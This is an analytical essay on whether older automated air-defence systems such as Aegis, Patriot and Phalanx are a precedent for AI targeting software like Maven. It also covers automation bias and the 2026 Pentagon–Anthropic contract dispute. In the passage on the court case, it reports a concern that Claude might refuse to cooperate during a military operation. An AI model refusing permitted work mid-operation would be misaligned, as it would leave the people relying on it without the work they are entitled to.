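# Whether older automated weapon systems are a precedent for AI in military targeting

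## What the older systems do, what AI targeting support does, and what a precedent can show

Since about 1980, armed forces have operated air-defence systems that can detect an approaching aircraft or missile, classify it as hostile and fire at it without waiting for a person's order. The best known are American: Aegis, which defends warships; Patriot, the Army's mobile missile battery; and Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships at close range. In the past decade, armed forces have also adopted software that uses machine learning to find possible targets in imagery and other data and submits them to people for approval. The United States relied on one such program, the Maven Smart System, in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Israel and Ukraine have their own programs.

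People who argue about this software often cite the history of air defence. Some point to Aegis and Patriot as proof that automation in the use of force is old and accepted. Others answer that machine learning is fundamentally different from anything in a 1980s missile battery. Critics of automated air defence think soldiers who used these systems learned to approve decisions the machine had already made, which would make air defence a bad example to follow. And some think earlier systems for compiling target lists are the right comparison, because they resemble Maven more closely than air defence does. Much of this disagreement depends on who does what, and when, in each system.

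The older air defences are rule-based, meaning that people wrote their criteria in advance, for instance as limits on speed, height and course. In a learned system, a training process fits the criteria to examples instead. AI targeting support is software that uses machine learning to find, rank or recommend targets for people to approve. Many writers call it an AI decision support system, or AI-DSS. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Patriot in its automatic mode fits that definition and Maven does not, so the older system is the more autonomous one on this measure. The label "AI" does little to distinguish the two. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, count Patriot and Aegis among the military's earlier forms of artificial intelligence because both contained expert systems, which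 are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

### An air-defence engagement, step by step

An engagement starts with a radar search. Patriot's radar sits on its own trailer and steers its beam electronically while the antenna stays still. A computer in a nearby truck, the engagement control station, runs the radar. According to the U.S. Army's field manual for crews, *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), that truck is the only part of the battery with people in it during the air battle. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two display consoles, and another soldier handles communications.

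When the radar picks up an object and keeps following it, the software opens a track, which is a record of the object's position, course, speed and height, shown on a screen with a number. From then on, both the software and the crew in the truck work from the track, and the crew do not see the object itself.

The next step is identification. Calfee (2003), in *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*, built a computer model of a cruiser's air-defence team from interviews with naval experts. The simulated crew used seven cues: an aircraft's altitude, speed, course, point of origin, radar emissions, response to a radio warning, and reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Radar emissions are stronger evidence than IFF replies, because a ship can check them with its own receivers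 and an enemy can hardly fake them, while a pilot can change some IFF codes. A missing IFF reply is also weak evidence because the equipment breaks, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned crews about this problem.

Calfee's simulation is a small-scale example of how a rule can turn such cues into a label. The program gives each cue a score, adds the scores, and uses thresholds to convert the total into "hostile", "suspect", "neutral", "unknown" or "friend". For example, an aircraft flies toward the ship (50 points) at medium altitude (60) and high speed (80). It came from an airfield in a hostile country (100) and has a radar of unknown type (50). It answers IFF in mode 3, which airliners also use (50), gives no reply in mode 4, an encrypted military mode (50), and ignores a radio warning (25). The total is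 465, which the program labels neutral at the lowest of its three threat levels, suspect at the middle level and hostile at the highest.

Those numbers come from a training aid that models the crew's reasoning, so they aren't evidence of how Aegis itself is coded. But they illustrate what "rule-based" means in practice, because anyone can retrace the sum, see that the threat level alone changed the answer, and argue about whether it should have. Calfee describes the scorer as an artificial neuron, the unit from which many learned systems are built. A modern image-recognition model also adds up weighted inputs, but it has millions of weights set by training, and no one can tell from them why the model classified a particular truck as a missile launcher.

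Once tracks are labeled "hostile", the software works out which of them threaten the defended area and in what order to engage them. According to *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the Army's 1997 manual, the system then either engages them automatically or waits for the operator's command, depending on the mode, and the operator can override any automatic decision to engage.

The computer then picks a launcher and sends it the launch command and the missile's first turn. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of another Army field manual, describes the rest of the flight. The radar acquires the missile, and a two-way data link opens between the missile and the control truck. The computer steers the missile close to the target. The missile's seeker then picks up radar energy reflected from the target, and the missile sends the readings to the ground, where the computer calculates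 the final corrections. A proximity fuse sets off the warhead. The battery evaluates and records the result.

A warship spreads the same work over more people. Calfee and Rowe (2004), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, divide it into detection, classification and response, and describe a team of eleven on the cruiser that runs air defence for a carrier group. Five of them mainly gather information from radar, electronic emissions, IFF and the data links with other ships. Four officers classify the contacts. If there is time, the team can question an aircraft by radio, warn it off, or send a fighter to look at it before resorting to a missile. Often there is little time. In the simulation, even a cautious officer takes at most 30 seconds to classify a contact, and if the radar detects an incoming missile late, the team may have less time than that.

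### What the operator does in each mode

Aegis and Patriot can both run through this sequence with people making nearly all of the judgments or almost none of them. Kahn and colleagues found the two systems' modes closely comparable.

In manual identification, the operator looks at each track and assigns the label. Patriot also has a single automatic identification mode, in which the software assigns labels based on the track's location, speed, IFF response and electronic emissions. Aegis divides the job among several "doctrines", the Navy's word for settings that the crew enters beforehand and can switch on separately or together. An IFF doctrine queries every track within the ranges and bearings the crew chose. An identification doctrine labels tracks that match a chosen altitude, speed and course. According to Calfee, crews typically use it to pick out airliners, which fly predictably.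 A drop-track doctrine removes false tracks, such as those caused by weather, from the screen. With these running, the operator chooses the criteria and watches for labels that look wrong, rather than labeling every contact.

Separate settings control firing. Under the Aegis doctrine called Auto-SM (for Standard Missile), the system identifies threatening tracks and alerts the crew, and a person must order the engagement. Calfee describes a setting in which the system readies the missile but fires it only when someone presses the fire button. In Patriot's equivalent, the semi-automatic engagement mode, the software detects, processes and ranks the targets, and the operator selects and engages them.

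In a supervised automatic mode, a system fires by itself at tracks that meet preset criteria, and an operator can stop it. Aegis does this under the doctrine called Auto-Special, and Patriot does it in its automatic engagement mode. The U.S. Army described the operators' work in this mode as primarily monitoring. Calfee and Rowe explain that the Navy wanted Auto-Special for fast anti-ship missiles that the radar finds very close to the ship, when a crew would react too slowly or make mistakes. The crew decides what sort of object the ship will shoot at before any missile appears. When one does appear, they can veto the engagement, but the veto is useful only if they can tell within seconds that the system is wrong.

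Patriot has separate settings for identification and engagement, so a crew can keep the firing decision while the software labels the tracks. The operator then decides whether to fire on a track that the software has already marked as hostile. Whether this counts as human control depends on whether the operator has the time, information and inclination to doubt the label. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no alarm sounded, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. Advocates of meaningful human control want a standard that would rule out both by requiring people to understand, judge and be able to stop a use of force, not merely approve it. The Patriot batteries that destroyed two allied aircraft in 2003 had misclassified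 them, but people also make identification errors. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down.

Phalanx is a simpler machine, a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar and fire control that can find, follow and shoot at an incoming missile without help from the rest of the ship. In their simulation, Calfee and Rowe give it a range of one nautical mile, which a missile flying just below the speed of sound crosses in about six seconds. That is too little time for a team of eleven to classify anything, so the crew instead decides whether to switch the automatic setting on and when to switch it off.

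Such brief supervision is defensible, if at all, because the system has a narrow operating envelope. The envelope is the kinds of object, place, time and threat for which engineers designed and tested the system. Auto-Special's envelope covers fast objects close to the ship and heading toward it. Patriot's is wider because the battery has to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones over a land battle and, since the upgrades of the 1990s, also stop ballistic missiles.

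### How a target moves through the Maven Smart System

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to apply computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to drone video that analysts had no time to watch. In Bateman and Manson's podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, mentions a case in which five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. The project's first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, had a larger aim. He wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. Google, an early contractor, left after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir built the map. By early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for it.

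Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* (2026) gives the most detailed public description of what a user sees. Baker, an outsider, reconstructed a partly secret system from Palantir's product demonstrations, conference talks and training material for military users. His account broadly matches the one Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave at a Palantir conference in March 2026, as reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

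The process starts with data fusion. Maven combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications and many other sources (about 179 feeds, according to Manson) on one map. Staff used to do this by hand, copying data between eight or nine programs. Computer-vision models then search the imagery for the kinds of objects they were trained to find, and give a confidence estimate for each one they detect.

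A person has to act before any of these becomes a candidate for attack. According to Baker, three clicks convert a point on the map into a formal detection and move it into the targeting queue. Each item in the queue is a target nomination, a proposal to attack a particular object or person, together with the evidence for it. Staff can also nominate targets from existing databases, where some entries are years out of date, as was apparently the case for the school in Minab that American forces struck on the first day of the war.

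The queue looks like a project-management board. Its columns stand for the stages of review and the applicable rules of engagement, and each nomination moves across them from left to right. The system later proposes ranked options for the strike. Stanley described it as identifying the friendly unit best placed to attack and generating courses of action that cover the route and the munitions. An officer picks one. According to Baker, the package then goes either to another officer for approval or straight to execution, depending on the user. In the second case, choosing from the ranked list is the last human decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that once someone has approved an artillery strike, Maven sends the target data and the fire order directly to the software used to command the guns, so nobody has to retype the coordinates.

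An AI-DSS uses less machine learning than its name implies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define one by six functions: it ingests data, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates the steps that carry out a decision, shares its knowledge base, and connects directly to other military systems. Much of that is ordinary software engineering. Maven clearly uses machine learning to detect objects in images, and probably for some of the fusion of data from different sensors. It is less clear how Maven ranks strike options. A program could do this with learned models, hand-written rules about range and availability, or both.

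Mixtures of this sort are normal. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military decision support back to the 1970s, when it ran on intricate hand-written decision trees, and describes a shift since then towards systems trained on data. It also describes another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, in which learned models detect objects in imagery and the user writes plain rules for when the program should raise an alert.

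Adapting the learned part to new circumstances is different from changing an Aegis doctrine. Manson recounts that in February 2022, when American staff began using Maven to help Ukraine, its models were not suited to snow or tanks. The staff collected more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight, using the long column of Russian vehicles on the road to Kyiv. A cruiser's crew changes the system's behaviour by entering a new speed or bearing, so it knows what it has changed. Retraining alters the model's criteria as a whole, so the staff have to test the model to learn what changed.

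Language models arrived late, in 2024, and accounts of what they add differ. Baker holds that they matter little, because they summarise documents and answer questions in plain English but do not detect targets, fuse sensor data or match weapons to targets. Manson agrees that they don't find the targets but adds that they speed up the steps leading to a decision. Klare gives them a larger role, saying that with Anthropic's Claude merged into Maven, commanders could generate target lists by category, such as radar stations or senior commanders, rank them by strategic importance, and get new lists within minutes of the damage reports. These accounts are compatible if finding an object and putting it on a list are separate acts. But if Klare is right, the language model is more than a convenience, because a program that orders a list of known objects has some influence over which ones a hurried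 staff looks at first, even if it detected none of them.

The time an officer has to review a target nomination can range from about a minute to a day. In Army exercises, a cell of 20 people using Maven handled as much targeting work as about 2,000 people did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That figure compares staffing in an exercise with staffing in a war, and doesn't measure the quality of the decisions. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Baker calculates that this means one decision every 3.6 seconds for the cell, or one every 72 seconds for each person if the 20 share the work evenly. Planned air strikes, however, follow a 72-hour cycle, of which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco allot about 24 hours to developing and nominating targets.

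### The two processes side by side

| | Air defence (Aegis, Patriot) | AI targeting support (Maven) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An aircraft or missile in flight, often heading for what the system defends | A vehicle, building, military site or person, often stationary and sometimes among civilians |
| Time available | Seconds to a few minutes | About a minute at the Army's target speed; a day or more in planned air strikes |
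| Source of the criteria | Rules that engineers and crews write in advance | Models fitted to examples, together with target databases and commanders' priorities |
| Human role | Set the mode and the criteria, then order each shot or watch and intervene | Turn a detection into a nomination, choose among ranked options, approve |
| Finding out about errors | Before firing: IFF, radio warnings, a look from a fighter. Afterwards: wreckage, a missing aircraft, recorded data | Before the strike: other sources, newer imagery. Afterwards: damage assessment, reports from the ground |

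A ship's crew learns more about an approaching track with each second, because they can observe whether it closes on the ship or turns away, and whether it answers the radio. A building does not move or respond, so staff rely on images, intercepts and old records. More time helps them only if someone uses it to look for newer information.

Errors also come to light differently. An air-defence crew's shooting down of an airliner becomes public within hours, but a damage assessment may well record a strike on a building that should not have been on the target list as a success, because the assessor's job is to check whether the weapon hit the building and what damage it did. To discover the mistake, someone has to check whether the building was what the nomination claimed, and the person best able to do that may be a resident or a journalist with no access to the system. Feeding damage reports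 straight back into new target lists, as Klare describes, speeds up the next round without asking anyone to make that check.

### Three uses of a precedent

To argue from precedent is to infer that what people accepted, or what happened, with an earlier system also holds for a later one, because the two are alike in the respects that matter. In the debate over AI targeting support, people argue this way for three purposes and often switch between them.

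A precedent can be used to argue that AI targeting support is permissible. On this argument, governments have accepted ships that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which navies have used for about forty years, so software that only recommends targets and leaves the decision to an officer must be acceptable too. A precedent can also be used to predict that the new software will work as Aegis and Patriot did, or fail in the same ways. Critics tend to use the history as a warning. They argue that automation in air defence made human control worse because operators came to watch the system instead of making decisions, and that AI targeting support will have the same effect on the staff who review nominations.

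For all three, the cases must be alike in the features that made the earlier result hold. Listing similarities or differences isn't enough. Someone who relies on the precedent has to establish what the earlier result was, work out which features produced it, and look for those features in the new case.

How far governments' acceptance of Auto-Special supports permitting AI in targeting depends on why they accepted it. If they accepted it because it shoots at missiles, which carry no people, in the last moments before they strike, when no crew could react in time, their acceptance has little bearing on a list of buildings that staff had a day to check. If they accepted it because a named officer switches it on and answers for the result, that reason may easily extend to Maven. Forty years of practice fit both explanations and so can't show which is right, but evidence about governments' reasons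 might.

When a precedent is used to predict how well a system will perform, the relevant features are technical. Patriot's record comes from software that compares a few measured quantities with written limits. Maven's detectors compare images with patterns from their training data, and they work better the more closely new images resemble that data, as staff working on Ukraine found when it snowed. Good results in air defence are evidence that a learned detector will perform well only to the extent that the same causes determine performance in both.

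A precedent used as a warning requires much less similarity between the machines. If Patriot operators accepted wrong labels because they had seconds to decide, had drilled by rote, and worked with a system that was usually right, the warning applies to people who review target nominations under similar conditions, even though one group launches interceptors and the other approves air strikes. An officer with 72 seconds per decision is in a position much closer to a Patriot operator's than an officer with a day is, even if both officers use the same version of Maven. The comparison therefore has to be between uses of the systems, including their tempo, training and staffing. Wood and colleagues similarly argue that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on context than on the system itself. They also argue that a criticism of one type of military AI will not always apply to another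 type. Praise for one type may not apply to another either.

Whether the older systems are a precedent therefore depends largely on how generally one describes the likeness. Patriot and Maven are both automated and both keep a human in the loop, but the same is true of many other systems, including some that nobody would defend. Each use of the precedent also rests on different features, so a person can consistently accept one and reject another. For example, someone could hold that the Patriot experience is a sound warning about hurried reviewers, that it provides almost no evidence of how often an image classifier will mistake a bus for a missile launcher, and that the acceptance of Auto-Special justifies very little beyond shooting down missiles.

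## The view that decades of accepted automation settle the question of principle

Some defenders of military AI think the moral debate started about forty years late. They point out that armed forces gave machines a part in the use of force long ago, and that most people who accept war at all regard the results as an improvement. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes this case. He has unusual authority on the subject because he oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. Schneider interviewed him for *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* in March 2026, just after the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic.

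Horowitz said that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. One example he gave is Phalanx, which an operator can switch to automatic when more missiles are coming than the crew can handle. Another is a missile that homes on the emissions of enemy radars. A pilot launches it believing that there is a hostile radar ahead and that it is a legitimate target. The missile then flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, all without human supervision. Horowitz said that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital, and that this risk already exists.

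An accident in 1999 shows what the lack of control can lead to. During NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a ground radar locked on to a NATO jet, which fired a radar-seeking missile in self-defence. The missile lost its target when the radar went off the air. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* reported that it came down in a suburb of the Bulgarian capital, about 40 miles from the Yugoslav border, and destroyed a house, apparently without injuring anyone. American aircraft were still firing the same type of missile over Iraq in 2003, so the accident evidently didn't make the weapon unacceptable to its users.

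### The argument in five steps

Horowitz was speaking in conversation, but his remarks fit together into an argument:

1. Delegation is old. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on autonomous weapons, noted in Just Security in 2014 that homing torpedoes date from the Second World War.
2. It is widely accepted. Dozens of militaries have such systems, and people who support military action at all generally think well of them.
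3. It has often made force more accurate. Horowitz's comparison is with the area bombing of the Second World War.
4. A commander stays responsible. American law and the laws of war require human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-seeking missile or an autonomous weapon system.
5. So delegation as such cannot be the objection to a new system. Anyone who objects has to point to something else, such as poor reliability.

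Premise 2 is weaker than it looks because people have accepted different things under the name of automation. Phalanx selects its own targets, but they are missiles. The radar-seeking missile can kill the people operating the radar, but a pilot chose to attack that radar. By the definition in the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets a human has decided on, and Horowitz himself puts the missile in that class. Scharre, quoted by Lipton (2023) in the New York Times, compares homing munitions to an attack dog that police send after a suspect they have picked, even though they can't call it back.

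There is much less precedent for weapons that search for their own targets and may also kill people. The Israeli Harpy flies over an area until it finds an enemy radar and then attacks it. Scharre, also writing in Just Security in 2014, called Harpy the only weapon then in use that searched a wide area in this way, and thought it curious that armed forces hadn't built more of them. Patriot is probably a better example for Horowitz than either of the two he chose, since in its automatic mode it can fire on a crewed aircraft. Anyone who objects to machines selecting which people to kill therefore has to address Patriot, even if they can dismiss Phalanx.

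The premise that automation has made weapons much more accurate is true. Horowitz estimated that a recent strike on a Hezbollah compound would once have taken tens of thousands of pounds of bombs from a couple of dozen aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre (2014) had earlier argued that precision-guided munitions reduced civilian suffering. But most of the gain in accuracy came from automating how bombs were steered to targets that people still chose. AI targeting support automates part of finding and choosing the targets, and a more accurate bomb does not help if the staff have chosen the wrong building. Better guidance could not have corrected the out-of-date database entry that apparently led to the strike on the school at Minab.

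As for responsibility, Schneider asked what use the legal rules are if the defence secretary doesn't care about them. Horowitz answered that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than a reason to object to autonomous weapons in particular. That seems right, but someone can take responsibility for a strike without having been able to judge it beforehand. NATO took responsibility for the house in Sofia, but nobody in NATO could have stopped the missile from hitting it.

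In an earlier essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Horowitz separated three ethical issues: whether autonomous weapons can work effectively, whether people can remain accountable for them, and whether leaving life-and-death decisions to machines undermines human dignity. Premise 3 bears on effectiveness and premise 4 on accountability. The argument's only point about dignity is that the concern hasn't stopped dozens of militaries from fielding such weapons. A person who thinks a machine must never select a human being to kill can consistently keep that view, but only by condemning Patriot's automatic mode as well. Few people in the debate seem willing to do that, so the conclusion in step 5 is strong against most actual opponents.

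### When a person in the loop makes things worse

Many people who accept some delegation still want a human in the loop, a person who must approve each attack before the system carries it out. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022), a philosopher at the University of Iowa, argues against making this a general rule, starting from ship defence. Whether a system works better with a person approving each shot is a matter of fact, and if it works better without one, safety can't be the reason for keeping the person there. This is hard to dispute for Phalanx, since a crew that spent its six seconds deliberating might lose the ship.

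Davidovic also thinks that human approval is often an illusion, even when there is plenty of time. Developers test these systems with operators in place, and when the operators and the software together get too many answers wrong, the developers change the screen or the training until the operators respond correctly more often. Davidovic imagines software that tells a ship's officers how likely an object is to be a legitimate target. The testers keep distrusting it when the object is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers take the misleading detail off the screen, the testers accept the software's correct answers, and accuracy goes up. But their agreement now depends partly on what the developers left out, and if a real school bus is there, the officers may have no way of noticing it.

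Davidovic's last argument concerns the choice of targets. Suppose a guard shoots someone who is wearing an enemy uniform, carrying a rocket launcher and approaching a base, and an automated defence applies the same description to everyone who approaches. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference if the data are equally good, and thinks any difference comes from which method works better. But the data may not be equally good. A description written in advance can fit a case its author never thought of, as "enemy radar" fits a radar on a hospital roof, and a person looking at the particular target might catch this. Davidovic could agree, since the human would be making the system work better.

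These arguments are enough to reject a rule that no weapon may fire without a human decision. Even people who want more human involvement tend to accept an exception for ship defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. It bases that figure partly on research into how quickly drivers take in a traffic scene. The group calls autonomy in lethal systems "a half-century-old reality" and would exempt defensive systems that need to respond faster.

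But Davidovic's point about testing also weakens the claim, often made alongside the continuity view, that AI targeting support is easy to accept because an officer approves every target. If developers can adjust a display until officers agree with it, an officer's approval is weaker evidence that the target is a good one. A defender of Maven who argues that human approval is often empty can't comfortably also argue that it makes Maven safe.

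### Missile defence in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Missile defence had been an example in philosophy, but in 2026 it came up in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose language model Claude was already running inside Maven. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Pentagon's AI work, wanted the company to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

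Michael argued from scenarios, which he described to Pirate Wires (2026). In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where everyone is asleep, and only a laser under AI control can shoot them down in time. In another, hypersonic missiles are approaching and there are 90 seconds to act. He also cited Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield that would be partly in space, where software might have to tell a warhead from decoys and pick a weapon to suit its trajectory. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported that he considered this low-risk because it happens in space and the system only targets something that is coming at you. He also asked who could oppose using the laser to defend the base.

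Hardly anyone objects to automated missile defence, and apparently Anthropic does not. Michael and Anthropic disagree about what the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said when Michael put the missile scenario to him in December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic was willing to make an exception but wanted the Pentagon to call each time it needed one. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesman called the story about asking permission "patently false" and said every draft of the contract would have allowed missile defence. Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his version. On either account, Anthropic accepted automated missile defence in some form.

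Amodei (2026) set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracies, and thought that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. His objection was that today's leading AI models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He said they also need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on reliability. He objected to surveillance because he considered that use incompatible with democratic values, however well the software worked. Emails that later came out in court show that Amodei held to the same two limits throughout, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic*.

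Horowitz believed in continuity, but he agreed with Anthropic that language models weren't ready for autonomous weapons. He told Big Technology Podcast's *Pentagon Insider* (2026) that the software for such a weapon should do something very specific, such as recognising Russian tanks, and that developers should train it on data for that purpose, not on "the slop of the Internet". He objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because he thought that nobody could define it and that it made people forget how much autonomy existing weapons have.

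The Pentagon's statements about what it wanted didn't quite match. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, while Michael was open in March about wanting the capability. But Michael was also careful about where he would use it. In *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), an episode of the podcast All-In, he said that a laser that misses a drone does little harm, but that he would accept less risk in a densely populated area. He said that if a system posed a real risk to civilians, the Pentagon would not consider it ready to launch.

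Michael and Amodei agreed that delegation is sometimes fine, depending on the case, but disagreed about who should judge the cases. Michael's main complaint was that he could not foresee every use over the next 20 years and so could not negotiate exceptions one by one. This is a serious argument about how to write a contract, but it gives no reason to extend the missile example to other uses. He called that example safe because the surroundings were empty and the object was already on its way to attack, and most of what "all lawful uses" would cover has neither feature.

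The courts have not settled the question of principle either. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, and the company sued. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that an appeals court upheld the exclusion in September under a procurement law, finding it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. A lower court had ruled against the Pentagon in August under a different law. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that in November the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case.

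### From "not wrong in itself" to "acceptable here"

If Horowitz's argument works, it refutes the claim that giving a machine part of the use of force is always wrong. Phalanx is enough to refute it, because a universal claim fails if there is one counterexample. But this shows only that some delegation is acceptable. A particular use of Maven could still be unacceptable, just as a new self-driving car could be unsafe even though there is nothing wrong in principle with letting a computer drive.

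When Schneider and Horowitz discussed that comparison, Horowitz offered a standard. If a system hits a specific target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old on a fifth cigarette, and a human is still accountable, he finds the ethical arguments against it unpersuasive. More generally, he thinks a weapon is ready when it is as good as or better than existing ones. This is a sensible test, but an empirical one that a system can fail. Asked by the All-In hosts when AI would make fewer mistakes than people, Michael said he didn't know and that it was "certainly not there" yet. For AI targeting support, the relevant evidence would be how often staff using the software approve a wrong target, compared with staff doing the same job without it, not how many navies own a Phalanx.

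Horowitz expects armed forces to meet the standard anyway, because nobody wants weapons to work more than the people whose lives depend on them, which gives commanders a strong incentive to get it right. This is convincing for Phalanx, where the crew may die if the gun misses. It is much less convincing for a target list, because the people who die when an officer approves the wrong building are usually far from the officer, who may never learn of the mistake. Even in air defence, the crew have a stronger incentive to avoid missing a missile than to avoid misidentifying an airliner, because only the first mistake endangers them.

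Comparing one decision at a time can also hide a rise in the total number of mistakes. In an invented example, a staff approves 100 targets a week and 4 of them are mistakes. New software halves the error rate to 2 percent and allows the same staff to approve 1,000. Each decision is now less likely to be wrong, but the number of mistaken strikes rises from 4 a week to 20. The extra strikes might be worth it if they shorten the war, but someone would have to make that case. Air defence doesn't raise this problem in the same way, because the enemy decides how many missiles a ship has to shoot down. The side that owns targeting software can choose to find more targets, and finding them faster is one reason to buy it.

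### Whether a precedent about weapons covers advice

Maven mostly gives advice, which seems to make the continuity argument easier. If a machine may fire a gun without human approval, surely it may suggest a target to an officer who is free to reject it. That officer has more control than someone who has launched a radar-seeking missile, which cannot be recalled.

The trouble with this view is that targeting software reverses the order in which people and machines do their parts. With Phalanx or a radar-seeking missile, a person first decides where, when and against what kind of thing to use the weapon, and the machine then acts within those limits. Targeting software first sorts through the data and produces a list, and a person then chooses from it. An officer can remove a wrong entry, but can't easily notice a better option that the software ranked low or a reason for doubt that it didn't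 display. A general can trust a gunner to hit a target without trusting the gunner's opinion on which village to attack, and permission for a machine to carry out a decision likewise doesn't obviously include permission to shape one.

The dispute with Anthropic also covered advice, though the missile scenarios drew most of the attention. Michael told Pirate Wires that the terms he found in 2025 prohibited using Claude to plan strikes with missiles or bombs. In November 2026 he was still complaining on CNBC that the company barred "battlefield management applications". *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reproduced his remarks. Amodei's statement is hard to reconcile with this, because he listed operational planning among the things Claude already did for the military and said that, to his knowledge, his two exceptions had not hindered its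 use. The accounts may partly concern different versions of the contract. The case for a shield against hypersonic missiles has very little bearing on whether a language model should help plan an air campaign, since someone could support either one and oppose the other.

Horowitz distinguishes autonomous weapons from what Claude does in Maven. He described Claude's role there as a "decision aid" and expected several layers of human review between its output and anything near the battlefield. He also noted that software running only in a remote data centre can hardly power an autonomous weapon, which generally has to work without a data link. By his classification, then, the autonomous weapons that the 40 militaries have are not examples of what Maven does.

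Horowitz is also more worried about Maven than about the weapons. He thinks armed forces are fairly cautious with weapons, and he is not very afraid of a rogue drone swarm in American hands. He sees a larger risk that senior commanders and political leaders who know little about AI will put too much trust in dashboards with increasingly specific recommendations. Soldiers in the field have standard procedures, training and strong personal reasons to be careful with their weapons, but he doubts that the same safeguards apply to these leaders. The history of Phalanx offers little reassurance about them, because the people who relied on it were crews trained to use it.

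## The view that AI targeting support is new in kind

Some people share Horowitz's worry about dashboards but draw the stronger conclusion that the history of air defence is a poor guide to software that helps choose targets. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Dan Summers argues that most earlier military technology gave armed forces more speed, accuracy or scale after a person had decided what to hit. He accepts that automated air defence went further, and calls it the closest comparison to today's targeting software because it can complete an engagement without human intervention. But it does so only within a narrow envelope and against parameters that people set in advance. He writes that AI "reaches the verdict itself", faster than anyone can question it.

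Taken literally, that last claim fits Patriot's automatic mode better than Maven, because with Maven an officer gives the approval. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote during the Iran campaign that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

Summers's point about the envelope and the parameters is stronger. A crew that switches on Auto-Special has mostly decided what the system will treat as a target before any missile appears. Staff who receive a target list may learn what the software treats as a target only from the list itself. Still, Patriot's envelope was already fairly wide, and a commander could restrict an image detector to one type of vehicle in one valley. Whether AI targeting support is a real break depends on several differences that are easy to confuse.

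### Use across the targeting cycle

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun 2025), a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, divides targeting into four phases. Commanders set goals, staff find targets and match weapons to them, forces carry out the attack, and staff assess the result. An autonomous weapon system works only in the third phase, while AI targeting support can work in the last three. Blanchard and Bruun think its use for setting goals is still mostly an aspiration. When staff are finding targets, for example, a program can propose a person because data on that person's habits resemble data on existing suspects. During the attack, an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a particular place.

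Decision support also extends well beyond targeting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists among its uses decisions about whom to detain and for how long. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to use it for ammunition resupply, and they report that Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025.

Breadth matters because an error at one step can affect later ones. If software wrongly labels a building as a barracks, the label may influence the choice of bomb and later the damage assessment. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from decision support indirect, since a person has to believe the output and act on it before anyone gets hurt. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies something can attack it immediately. Their comparison therefore locates the danger of decision support in people's judgement, where a weapon's safety features may not help, but it doesn't make decision support the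 more dangerous of the two.

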